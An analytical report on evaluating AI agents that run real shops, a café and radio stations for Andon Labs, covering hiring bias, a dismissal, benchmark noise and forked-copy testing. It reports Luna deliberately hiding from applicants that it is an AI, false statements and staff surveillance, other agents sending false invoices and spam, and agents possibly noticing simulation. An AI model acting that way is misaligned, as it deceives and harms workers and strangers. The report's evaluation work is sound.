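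An applicant's choice of writing tool can matter too. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. They removed each résumé's opening summary and had a model write a new one from the rest of the text. They then showed the same model both summaries in random order and asked it to pick the stronger one.

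The larger models usually chose their own summaries over those written by people. After adjusting for the quality of the writing, Xu and colleagues put the bias at between 67% and 82% for the major models. The bias is the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the person's. A bias of 82% means that the model would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9% of the time, while a bias of 67% means it would choose its own roughly 84% of the time.

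It is less clear that the models favoured their own writing in particular. GPT-4o had no consistent preference for its own summaries over other models', so it may favour writing by language models in general. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to Llama 3.3's by 69 points and to GPT-4o's by 28 points. The adjustment for quality, which used measures such as length and tone and the opinions of 18 human judges, may also have missed some real advantages of the models' writing. But both summaries described the same person, so an employer gains little by preferring either.

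The test also exaggerates how much the bias would affect hiring. When two summaries describe the same applicant, even a slight preference can decide nearly every pair, but real applicants also differ in experience. In simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If people who wrote their own had a 20% chance, those who used the model would have about a 25% to 32% chance. The effect was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

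Xu and colleagues tried two remedies: telling the model to ignore who had written a résumé, and combining its vote with those of smaller models. These reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. They didn't test any Claude models, so it isn't known whether Luna favours applicants who write their résumés with Claude. Andon Labs could easily check this by repeating the test with the applications Luna has received.

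### AI interviews for 70,000 applicants

Résumé tests end before anyone starts work, whereas Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, followed about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines and tracked those who were hired for up to a month on the job. A recruitment firm randomly assigned each applicant to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interviews and a standardised test.

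Among applicants assigned to a human interviewer, 8.70% received an offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned to the AI. This is an increase of 12%, or about one extra offer per hundred applicants. The number who started work rose by 18%, and the number still employed after 30 days rose by 17%. Because these last two increases are almost equal, people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for a month as those hired after a human one.

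Professional recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. According to Jabarian and Henkel, its interviews brought out more information relevant to the hiring decision. This may be why recruiters made more offers, but it is weak evidence of how well an AI would make those decisions. An agent like Luna both asks the questions and judges the answers, so an applicant who tells it a good story may never have to convince anyone more sceptical.

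Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to do so.

### How Luna and Mona found their staff

Mona advertised for a barista, screened the résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers, according to Fortune. Luna hired for the store in much the same way. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and offered some applicants work after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes. Luna rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they lacked retail experience.

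It is not entirely clear whether Andon Labs or Luna decided to hire people. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) lists hiring among the tasks that Andon Labs gave Luna. In the launch post quoted by blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon Labs wrote that Luna advertised the jobs because it knew it needed staff. If the second account is right, Luna showed more initiative in hiring staff than it later did in supervising them.

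Luna was less careful with contractors. It tried to hire a painter for the storefront and chose one in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with the alphabetical location menu on the review site Yelp. An error like this is unlikely in a simulation, where testers usually give the agent simple tools that work.

Accounts differ on how openly Luna told applicants that it was an AI. According to The Next Web, it did not always say so unless asked, and it left this out of the job advertisement because it concluded that the information "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, describes Luna as more selective, withholding the fact when it judged that telling applicants would make hiring harder. Both accounts present the omission as deliberate, and neither mentions Luna denying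 that it was an AI.

Most applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment preferred the AI interviewer, which casts some doubt on Luna's reasoning. But people may accept an AI for one interview and still not want one as a manager. Applicants with lower test scores were also more likely to choose the AI, which fits Luna's reasoning that it could lose good applicants in particular.

Even if Luna was right, its silence would harm applicants. Someone might turn down another job before learning that software would set their shifts. Testers could measure this harm by recording whether each applicant found out from the advertisement, during the interview, after the offer or only after starting work.

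A simulation could have revealed that Luna would leave out the fact that the manager is an AI. Andon Labs would need real job seekers to find out how many people would be put off by knowing this. It could mention the AI manager in a random half of its advertisements and compare the applications, as long as it told everybody before the interview.

### Why two hires cannot reveal bias

Luna started with two full-time employees. Suppose ten women and ten men had applied, all equally suitable, and Luna had picked two at random. Both hires would be the same sex 47% of the time (9 in 19). The impact ratio for the other sex would then be zero, the worst possible value, even though Luna had treated all the applicants alike.

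Detecting a small bias takes thousands of applicants. To have an 80% chance of finding a gap between selection rates of 50% and 47%, a tester would need about 4,300 applicants in each group. A store that employs a few clerks won't have that many.

Andon Labs could test for bias without hiring anyone else by changing the names on its existing applications and giving them to the same model with the same scaffold. A few hundred runs would show whether names affect Luna's shortlist. They would not cover the phone calls, where an accent or a pause might also influence the decision.

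### Missing staff and a forgotten handbook

Luna's first serious problem as a manager came the day after the store opened. According to The Next Web, it lost the staff schedule and e-mailed all the employees to ask whether one of them could come in. Moneywise instead reports that Luna forgot to schedule anyone that day. The difference matters because a better memory would help only if Luna had made a schedule. On another occasion, Luna arranged for a technician and an Andon Labs employee to be at the store early on a Sunday, when the employee was not due to work.

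Luna also failed to prepare its staff to work without it. In June, two visitors from the Beth Israel Deaconess medical centre tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The clerk on duty could not take their money because nobody had authorised any way to pay without Luna. The visitors exchanged e-mails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs they ordered arrived broken.

Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests they received, according to TechFeed's Japanese summary of an article by The Decoder. Luna also approved a seven-day working week, which may have violated California labour law. State law can entitle employees to extra pay for the seventh day, so an owner might learn of the mistake only from a complaint or an unexpected wage bill.

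In August 2026, Andon Labs reported that Luna had dismissed an employee. Andon Labs knew of no earlier case of an AI manager doing so. Six days before hiring this person, Luna had written a staff handbook. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts.

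The employee was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came on the ninth shift at the latest, and the first warning was probably due within weeks. But Luna had lost track of the handbook and, according to TechFeed, recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The employee also bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

On one shift, the employee was working alone and opened the store 68 minutes late. At its average rate of sales in the spring, the store would have lost about one sale. An agent that watches only the accounts could easily miss a problem like this in such a quiet store.

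Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit". The wording was leading, but Luna still recommended a warning at first. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes this as a formal warning, while TechFeed describes it as only a verbal one. Someone at Andon Labs then pointed out that the employee had already received warnings.

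Luna now reviewed the whole record and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the misuse of the card and the ignored instructions. It proposed a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

Luna's handbook required a warning before dismissal, so a formal warning was a reasonable first suggestion if Luna did not remember the earlier ones. It is unclear how many warnings Luna had given. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months. But according to TechFeed, Andon Labs had previously reported that Luna and Mona gave no warning for any of 27 unexcused late arrivals. The two reports may concern different periods or employees. If Luna did issue the warnings, it had forgotten both the warnings and the handbook.

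Lukas Petersson believes a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner. This is plausible, though no human manager dealt with the same person. He also warns that AI companies increasingly train their models to pursue goals ruthlessly, so later agents may be less patient.

The dismissal should not count as Luna's decision alone, because Andon Labs raised the subject, hinted at the answer and supplied a missing fact. But the company's employees could have rejected the recommendation, and Luna could have insisted on a warning, so the episode gives some evidence of how an agent weighs a complete record.

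### Seven models, one employee and one applicant

Andon Labs replayed the case three times with each of seven models. Four models recommended dismissal every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The more capable models tended to recommend dismissal more consistently. In an additional test, the much older GPT-4o recommended it in only 20% of its runs.

With only three runs per model, a model that recommends dismissal half the time has a one-in-eight chance of doing so in every run and the same chance of never doing so. The results also cover only one employee, whose record was unusually bad. To find out whether a model is too harsh, a tester would need to include employees who were late a few times for good reasons.

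Luna's main failure was that it didn't raise an employee's lateness itself, so a test that points out the lateness and asks a model what to do is not enough. To find out whether another model would raise it, Andon Labs would have to start the replay weeks earlier, with the handbook in the agent's notes and the late arrivals coming in one by one among its other work.

Luna was just as lenient when it looked for a replacement. One applicant's record raised several concerns, including frequent job changes, but the models recommended hiring this person in all 21 replays. They described the job changes as broad experience. After Andon Labs reminded them of the dismissed employee's behaviour, in 18 of the 21 replays they decided to check references first.

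The reminder had less effect than this suggests. Luna could not reach any of the applicant's references, but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and then again recommended hiring. The models did the same in 17 of 21 replays. Andon Labs eventually required at least one successful reference check, and the applicant did not get the job because there was none.

Nobody can now find out whether Luna was right about this applicant or about the computer science students it rejected. An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them, a limitation statisticians call the selective labels problem. The applicant might have been late for 17 of 23 shifts or might have become the store's best clerk. An agent that turns away many good applicants can have the same record as one that turns away none, because the record covers only the people it hired.

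Replaying a hiring decision with other models doesn't solve this problem, because it only adds opinions about the applicant and doesn't show how they would have performed in the job. Jabarian and Henkel avoided part of the problem by randomly assigning applicants to one of two ways of interviewing and measuring retention among all applicants, not just those who started work. This let them compare the two ways of interviewing, but not find out how any rejected applicant would have done.

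A large employer could learn more by hiring at random from the applicants who narrowly pass or fail the agent's test, then comparing the work of those the agent would have rejected with that of the other hires. A store with two clerks has too few jobs for this. It could ask experienced shop managers to judge the same applications without seeing Luna's assessments, but they might make the same mistakes.

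### What guaranteed pay changes

Andon Labs is the formal employer and guarantees the staff's pay, so, in the company's words, "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". Petersson said the company would also step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Without human review, an employee could lose their job over something the agent made up.

These protections did not prevent the dismissal of the employee who was late, but they change how people respond to the agent. Felix Carson, the clerk who ignores some of Luna's requests, knows that Andon Labs pays his wages regardless of Luna's assessment of him. An employee whose pay depended on Luna might leave the shop floor unattended when it asked, or answer its messages at night. The experiment therefore probably understates how much harm a bad agent could do as an ordinary employer.

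Because of the guarantee, we also can't tell whether Luna would cut shifts, delay wages or dismiss someone if it had hired too many people. A simulation could test this without putting anyone's income at risk.

A log of the agent's requests should include every dismissal it recommends, even those that Andon Labs stops. Reviewers should record their own decision before reading the agent's reasons, because a confident list of accusations can be persuasive even when some are false.

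### What the law requires employers to measure

One of the most specific rules is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. Employers may use certain automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity and by combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

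An employer without enough data of its own can use test data, so a shop with two hires could rely on something like a résumé test. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The law does not apply to dismissals, so a New York store run like Andon Market might have to audit how its agent chose a clerk but not how the agent decided to dismiss one.

The European Union's AI Act treats software as high-risk if its intended uses include selecting applicants, evaluating employees or deciding on promotions and dismissals. Developers of such software have to examine their data for possible bias, test the software's accuracy and build in automatic logs, while employers have to assign competent people to oversee it. The Act does not prescribe an impact ratio. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to December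 2, 2027 for employment software.

American courts are also considering whether a company that supplies a screening tool can be liable for the tool's results. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man over 40 sued the software company Workday after applying unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs through its platform. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. According to *From Hire to Fire*, the court allowed the case to proceed as a nationwide collective action on the basis of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it.

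The court took this step for the age claim in May 2025. The decision was a preliminary one about whether other applicants could join the case, and the court did not find that the software had discriminated. To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs will need evidence of how the tools affected older and younger applicants. New York's audits would not provide that evidence.

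## Measuring a business that cannot be rerun

Andon Labs can't rerun the spring of 2026 to find out how the applicants Luna rejected would have done as clerks, or how another model would have run the store. In his talk, Petersson calls this the "N = 1 problem", where N is the number of cases. Testers can repeat a simulated year as often as they like, but it lacks a live store's real customers, and the agent may notice that it is simulated.

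### One spring, three models

Luna's Claude model changed twice between March 4 and June 22. Over the same weeks, the publicity from the opening faded and the season changed. If sales rose or fell after a switch, any of these changes could be the reason. A comparison with the café doesn't isolate the model's effect either, because the city, rent and products differ along with the models.

Andon Labs' radio stations allow a fairer comparison. The company runs four at once, each with a different model as its DJ and manager, so all four faced the same season and the same news. By late June, Claude's station had about 60% of the listeners. But each model had only one station, and a single popular post could have created Claude's lead. Petersson does not know whether listeners prefer Claude's taste in music or the way it interacts with them.

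With a single store, Andon Labs could switch between two models from week to week in a random order, so that the season and any publicity would affect both about equally. But the store made only about 48 sales a week in the spring. At that rate, even if customers came independently of each other and nothing else changed, Andon Labs would need about 34 weeks per model, or almost 16 months in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in the number of sales. By comparison, the store went through three models in 16 weeks. Each model would also inherit the other's stock, notes and promises to customers.

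### How much of the ranking is luck?

The 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench ran during the same 77 hours, so the three models operated in the same season. Luck still affected the results, and Andon Labs published enough detail to estimate by how much.

The standard deviation, which measures how widely a model's five results spread around their average, is about $171 for Claude Fable 5.2, $95 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $73 for Gemini 4 Neon. On average, Astra lost $113 less per business than Fable 5.2. The standard error of that difference estimates how much it would vary if each model started five new businesses. It is the square root of 171²/5 + 95²/5, or about $88, so the difference is 1.3 standard errors.

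| Comparison | Gap in average loss | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Chance of such a gap between equal models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra and Fable 5.2 | $113 | $88 | 1.3 | 24% |
| Astra and Neon | $167 | $54 | 3.1 | 1.6% |
| Fable 5.2 and Neon | $54 | $83 | 0.6 | 55% |

Only the gap between Astra and Neon is hard to explain by chance, and even that evidence is weaker than it looks, because three comparisons give three chances of finding a lucky gap. A simple correction multiplies the 1.6% by three, giving about 5%. Astra probably does lose less than Neon under these rules, but the trial can't show whether Fable 5.2 ranks first, second or third.

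One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, lost $503, half of Fable 5.2's total loss. Without it, Fable 5.2's average loss would be about $128, and the gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra would shrink from $113 to $38. Petersson told Latent Space that he likes scores in dollars because they have no ceiling, so a better model can always score higher. But a single extreme result can dominate an average. If the true gap is $113 and results vary as much as they did here, Andon Labs would need about 24 businesses per model for an 80% chance of detecting it.

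The same data give somewhat stronger evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at selling. Four of its five businesses sold something, while none of Astra's did. If the two models were equally likely to make a sale, a split this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The sales figures are therefore more useful than the ranking to an owner who wants an agent that can find customers.

These calculations account for differences between businesses but not between weeks. All 15 businesses started on November 30, and Faisal points out that the holidays skewed the market. A Christmas-themed business such as Santa Picked Up would presumably do worse in March.

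### Sixteen quiet weeks

Average profit is a poor measure of the risk of rare, serious errors, such as a false invoice or an illegal dismissal. Suppose an agent runs a shop for 16 weeks, about the period covered by Luna's dashboard, without a serious error. If the chance of such an error in any one week is p, and the weeks are independent, the chance of 16 weeks without one is (1 − p)¹⁶. This falls to 5% when p is about 17%, so the owner can rule out only weekly rates above about 17% with 95% confidence.

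A rate of 17% a week would mean about nine serious events a year, which few owners would accept. To rule out an average of more than one a year, the shop would need about three years without one.

The weeks of a real shop are not independent. In April, Luna botched the staff schedule so badly that the store had to close for three days, according to The Star. If the closure had run from one week into the next, one error would have disrupted two weeks. A false entry in the agent's notes can cause trouble for as long as it stays there, and one customer's successful trick may lead others to try it. When errors cluster, a long quiet period provides less information than its length suggests. If the weeks effectively come in blocks of four, 16 quiet weeks are only four observations, which would still be compatible with trouble in 53% of blocks.

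Changing the model shortens the record further. If each of Luna's three models had run the store for about five weeks without a serious event, the upper limit on each model's weekly rate of such events would be 45%. Operators also repair the scaffold after an error, which makes the following weeks safer but means that the earlier weeks are no longer a record of the same agent.

An error can take months to surface, as with the false police tip and the wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot. A tester should therefore wait before counting a week as free of serious events, and should search the transcripts as well as the complaints.

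Counting how many times an agent could have done something is often better than counting the weeks it ran. Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests they received. If these requests were independent and typical, the true share of refusals is below 11% with 95% confidence. We can't calculate a similar limit for fraud without knowing how often the agent could have profited from it. An agent that never sent a false invoice in 16 weeks may have been honest, or it may never have run short of customers, which happened to Qwen 3.8's agent.

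### A ledger for Andon Market

How well a live business did also depends on what its operators count. A useful ledger would have separate lines for the operating result (sales minus goods, wages and other running costs), the cost of the model, the rent, open commitments, human help and external harm. The table shows these for Andon Market from March 4 to June 22, where figures are available. The rent is $7,500 a month on a three-year lease, which is assumed to have begun around the start of this period.

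| Line | Known | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating result | $17,194 in sales | Cost of goods, wages and furnishings |
| Model cost | $15,744 | Whether the store's account pays it |
| Rent | About $27,000 | Any deposit or rent-free period |
| Open commitments | About $240,000 in rent until 2029 | What another tenant would pay; notice owed to staff |
| Human help | Examples only | Hours spent |
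| External harm | Examples only | People affected, their time and money |

The store looks like a modest success or a heavy loss depending on which of these lines a reader includes.

| What is counted | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Sales | $17,194 |
| Sales minus model cost | $1,450 |
| Sales minus model cost and rent | About −$25,600 |
| Change in the bank balance | About −$33,400 |
| Change in the bank balance, if Andon Labs paid the model cost separately | About −$49,100 |

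The bank balance can't include all the costs. The account started with $100,000, took in sales and ended with $66,612, which means about $50,600 left it. Rent and model fees would leave only about $7,800 of that for stock, furnishings and wages. Two full-time clerks would work about 830 hours in the ten weeks after the opening, so even if all $7,800 went to wages, they would earn about $9 an hour, below the legal minimum. Andon Labs must therefore have paid some of the costs from elsewhere, and the true loss was probably larger than $33,400.

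A business's measured performance also depends on how its purchases are valued. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. If the accounts value them at cost, they show no loss, although the store will probably never sell them all. A score that counts only cash can make the opposite error with the radio stations, which Petersson says spend their income almost as soon as it arrives, partly on new songs. A station can play a song for years, so such a score makes this spending look worse than it is.

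Luna's model fees equaled 92% of the store's sales, whereas GPT-6 Astra's fees for a simulated year come to about 5% of its final balance. Without model fees, the loss Bottleneck Labs published for its seven agents would be almost nine times smaller. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes the company's one-agent trial, in which the agent had unlimited tokens and so had no financial reason to limit its use of them.

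A cheaper model would reduce the store's losses but not eliminate them. In Andon Labs' simulation, GPT-6 Sol earned 93% as much as GPT-6 Astra for an eighth of the price. If the store had sold just as much using a model that cost an eighth as much as Luna's, it would have had about $15,200 left after model fees. That is much less than the rent, and the store would also have had to pay for stock.

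It would be unfair to lower Luna's score for a lease that Andon Labs signed, but the owner still has to pay the rent. The ledger should therefore record who made each decision, so that a reader can add up the financial results of the agent's choices separately from the owner's costs. The agent should also get no credit for savings that people made for it.

Human help could easily wipe out the small surplus of sales over model cost. The $1,450 comes to about $91 a week. If an operator's time is worth $50 an hour, less than two hours of help a week would use that up, and even half an hour a day would come to 3.5 hours. People at Andon Labs did do some work for the store. Pandey reports that they reviewed and carried out the dismissal Luna recommended, and they also had to deal with the broken checkout tool.

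Harm, the last line of the ledger, is the hardest to fill in. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, lists false statements by Luna and the surveillance of staff. The entry's summary is AI-generated and gives no number of people or hours, so it can't be entered as an amount, but it is a reason to look for harm in the store's records.

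Testers should also distinguish attempted harm from actual harm. Bottleneck Labs' agents billed strangers for $12,431 and collected nothing from them. The actual harm was mostly the time people spent on invoices and spam. If each of the 2,797 e-mails took ten seconds to read and delete, the total was less than eight hours. But nobody paid because of luck and the company's quick action, so an agent that tries to collect money it hasn't earned is dangerous even when it fails.

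External harm also shouldn't simply be subtracted from profit, because the owner keeps the profit while suppliers, police officers and strangers lose time. Willison objected that the café used such people's time without asking them, and his objection would be just as strong if the café made money.

### Do simulated scores predict live ones?

If simulated scores predicted live results, testers could skip most live trials. Checking this requires models that have been tested both ways. The table lists the closest matches between Vending-Bench 2 and live businesses. Where the exact version used in a live business has no simulated score here, the table uses a related model's score.

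| Model in the live business | Simulated balance | Live result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $16,484 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Average loss of $256, 1 sale |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $15,515 (GPT-6 Astra) | Average loss of $89, no sales |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | Average loss of $203, 11 sales |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No revenue (Bottleneck Labs) |
| Grok 4.5 | $3,887 | No revenue (Bottleneck Labs) |
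| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Somewhat better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at the café |

For the three models in Make Me a Million-Bench, the simulation ranks Gemini first, GPT second and Claude third. In the live businesses, the order is GPT, Claude, Gemini by profit and Claude, Gemini, GPT by sales. Each live ranking agrees with the simulation on only one of the three pairs of models, so the simulation appears to predict live results poorly.

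It is very weak evidence, though, because closely related models can earn very different amounts. Fable 5.1 earned $5,422 in the simulation, and the next version, Fable 5.2, earned 78% more. If Neon or GPT-6.2 Astra differs that much from the related model used in its place, the simulated order could be completely different. Andon Labs could remove this doubt cheaply by running five simulated years for each of the three models, which would cost about $12,000 even at GPT-6 Astra's price.

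Three models would still be too few. They can finish in six orders, so a simulation with no predictive power would get the order exactly right one time in six. With four models, the chance falls to one in 24. A good but imperfect simulation will rank some pairs wrongly, so testers would need considerably more than four models to distinguish it from one with no predictive power.

Noise in the live trial can also make a correct forecast look wrong. Suppose the simulation correctly predicted that one model would lose $50 less per business than another. If the standard error of the difference were $88, as it was between Astra and Fable 5.2, the live trial would put the two models in the wrong order about 28% of the time.

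Two of Bottleneck Labs' agents used the same model versions that Andon Labs had tested in the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had earned about two and a half times as much as Grok 4.5 in the simulation, but neither earned anything from real customers. Their conduct did differ, with Grok 4.5's agent sending far more unwanted e-mail. A trial in which every agent earns zero cannot confirm or refute a forecast about profit, but it can still test a forecast about conduct.

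The tasks differ too, since the agents in both live trials had to find their own customers. A simulated score might therefore predict how well an agent would restock an established shop but not how well it would start one. The café is the nearest live counterpart to the vending machine, but Andon Labs has compared only two models there, one after the other. Even if GPT-5.5 really was better than its predecessor, a random guess would have had a 50% chance of predicting that, so a correct prediction from the simulation would be weak evidence that its scores carry over to live businesses.

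Models with nearly equal scores on general benchmarks can also perform very differently on office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The two are roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's benchmark index, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on the real tasks, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. These were research tasks, which differ from running a shop.

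### Replaying one song request

For testing single decisions, Andon Labs has a better method than running more shops. The method came from an incident at Gemini's radio station, which played "Erika" at a listener's request. Other listeners then pointed out that it had been a well-known marching song of the German army under the Nazis, and the DJ apologised on air on June 6.

The incident proves that Gemini can make this mistake, but it could have been a one-off. Petersson can't set up enough radio stations to see how often it happens, so Andon Labs made a forked copy.

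Andon Labs starts with everything the station's agent had accumulated before the song request, such as its messages, notes and records of past broadcasts. It then copies the environment, including the agent's tools, and cuts the copy off from the real station. The history is real up to the request, which now arrives again. The model decides what to do, and software handles whatever follows. Andon Labs then resets the copy to the same starting point and repeats the test with the same model or a different one.

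The company ran 25 trials with each of four models. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each model's true rate. For Gemini and Grok, the intervals are based on the assumption that they played the song 13 and 23 times, the lowest counts that match what Petersson reported.

| Model | Trials in which it played the song | Plausible true rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.3 | Over 90% | 74% to 99% |
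| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About half | 31% to 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | Below 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | None | Below 11% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. They also show how misleading one live incident can be. If Gemini plays the song about half the time, its station could just as easily not have played it that day, and nobody would have suspected a problem. Petersson's talk described no such incident with Grok, yet Grok was the most likely to play the song.

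In several trials, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the song had negative historical associations and required care, but played it anyway. A tester who searched the reasoning for signs of caution would have marked these trials as successes.

The 25 trials repeat one request, so they measure how much a model's answer varies under identical conditions. A model that recognises "Erika" might still play a less famous song with the same history, and a cleverer request might persuade Opus 4.8. The number of such broadcasts a station makes in a year is the number of such requests it receives times the chance that it plays one, and the copy measures only that chance.

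Three of the four models also took over a station that a different model had run. Opus 4.8, for example, read the records of Gemini's station and continued from there. An owner replacing one model with another in a running business needs this kind of result. It is less informative about a station that Opus had run from the start, which might have attracted different listeners and never received the request.

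### What a copy preserves

Petersson says that forking greatly reduces evaluation awareness, and that for the first few turns a model cannot tell that it is in a copy. On stage, he copied the San Francisco store and asked its agent whether it thought it was in a simulation. It answered that it was running "a very real store". This is encouraging, but a single answer is weak evidence of what a model believes. Later turns are more of a concern, because the copy's inbox fills up with software-written messages and its web searches may return news from after the date of the fork.

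He then told the agent to delete every file on its computer, and it refused. No owner would try this on a live store, so copies are useful for dangerous tests even when the tester needs only one trial. But the copies must be isolated. If a copy's e-mail still works, an agent that believes its store is real will order real goods, and the wholesaler will receive one order from the store and another from every copy.

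A copy preserves the stock, the prices, the bank balance and all earlier promises, so it is most reliable for testing the next decision. In the radio test, the tester had all the evidence as soon as the model played the song or refused, because nobody else had to act.

Most business decisions can't be rerun exactly, because their results depend on how other people respond. Suppose Andon Labs makes three simulated copies of the café as it was just before Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes. The first copy places the same order, the second orders five kilograms of fresh tomatoes instead, and the third asks the wholesaler for a discount. Andon Labs knows what happened after the first order and can make a fair estimate for the second from that week's sandwich sales, as long as the café didn't run out. But if the real Mona never asked for a discount, nobody knows how the wholesaler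 would have answered, so a language model has to write the reply. From then on, the copy has the same weakness as Vending-Bench, because its results depend partly on simulated responses.

The problem grows with every turn. If the simulated wholesaler grants the discount, the copy has more money the next day and may then order more and lower its prices. After a month, the copy's results could depend more on the software than on the café's history. Similarly, a copy can show whether a model would dismiss a clerk, but not whether the other clerk would then resign.

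Testers can measure how quickly this happens. They could copy the café into a simulation as it stood before a decision whose consequences they know, repeat Mona's actions there, and compare the simulated wholesaler's reply with the one Mona received. If the simulated wholesaler accepts late cancellations that the real one refused, testers have little reason to trust its replies to new requests. With a few hundred old e-mails, Andon Labs could find out which kinds of reply the software predicts well. It could then run copies only for as many turns as the predictions stay accurate, or have an experienced wholesaler write the difficult replies.

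### An agent that decides but does not act

An owner who doesn't want to hand the shop over to an agent can leave a human manager in charge and run the agent alongside. The agent receives the same e-mails, stock counts and sales figures as the manager, at the same time. Each day it writes down what it would order, charge or reply, but the scaffold doesn't carry out any of it. The manager makes the real decisions without seeing the agent's, and the tester compares the two sets of decisions.

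Comparing the agent with a manager at the same business removes much of the single-case problem. Both face the same street, season and weather every day, so these can't explain a difference between them. Because suppliers and customers deal only with the manager, the agent can't harm them.

Some of the decisions are easy to score. Suppose a loaf costs the café $3 and brings in $15 when sold as sandwiches, and all other costs stay the same. The manager orders 30 loaves and uses 26, so the café earns 26 × $15 − 30 × $3, or $300. If the agent had proposed 50 loaves, that order would have earned $240, because 24 loaves would have gone to waste. An order of 20 would also have earned $240, because the café would have run out. A café could make the same calculation from its own records every evening.

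The calculation fails on days when the manager runs out of bread. If all 30 loaves are gone by two o'clock, nobody knows whether the agent's 50 would have been too many. The tester should either leave these days out of the scoring or record how many customers ask for a sandwich after the bread is gone. Leaving them out favours cautious agents because it removes the busiest days.

Many disagreements between the agent and the manager have no such answer. If the manager hires one applicant and the agent prefers another, the tester sees only how the manager's choice works out. Managers also make mistakes, so a tester who counts every disagreement as an error would reward an agent for repeating those mistakes.

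The largest weakness of a parallel run is that the agent never faces the consequences of its own decisions. If it orders 6,000 napkins on Monday, they don't arrive, and on Tuesday it sees only the stock the manager sensibly ordered. At the real café, one bad order often led to another, and Luna's trouble with the handbook developed over weeks. A parallel run can reveal a single bad decision, but it can't show a long decline because it resets the business every day.

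The agent will also notice that its orders never arrive. If the tester doesn't explain why, the agent may conclude that the wholesaler has lost them and write angry e-mails, which won't be delivered. If the tester tells the agent that it is only an adviser, it may propose bolder actions than it would take with real money. The transcripts then need the same checks for evaluation awareness as in a simulation.

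To learn how real counterparties respond, the owner eventually has to let the agent act. The owner could start with a few cheap goods that keep well, such as napkins, and randomly choose each week whether the agent or the manager orders each product. The scaffold would cap each order at, say, $50. After 20 weeks with five products, the agent and the manager would each have placed about 50 real orders under the same conditions, and the agent would have spent at most about $2,500.
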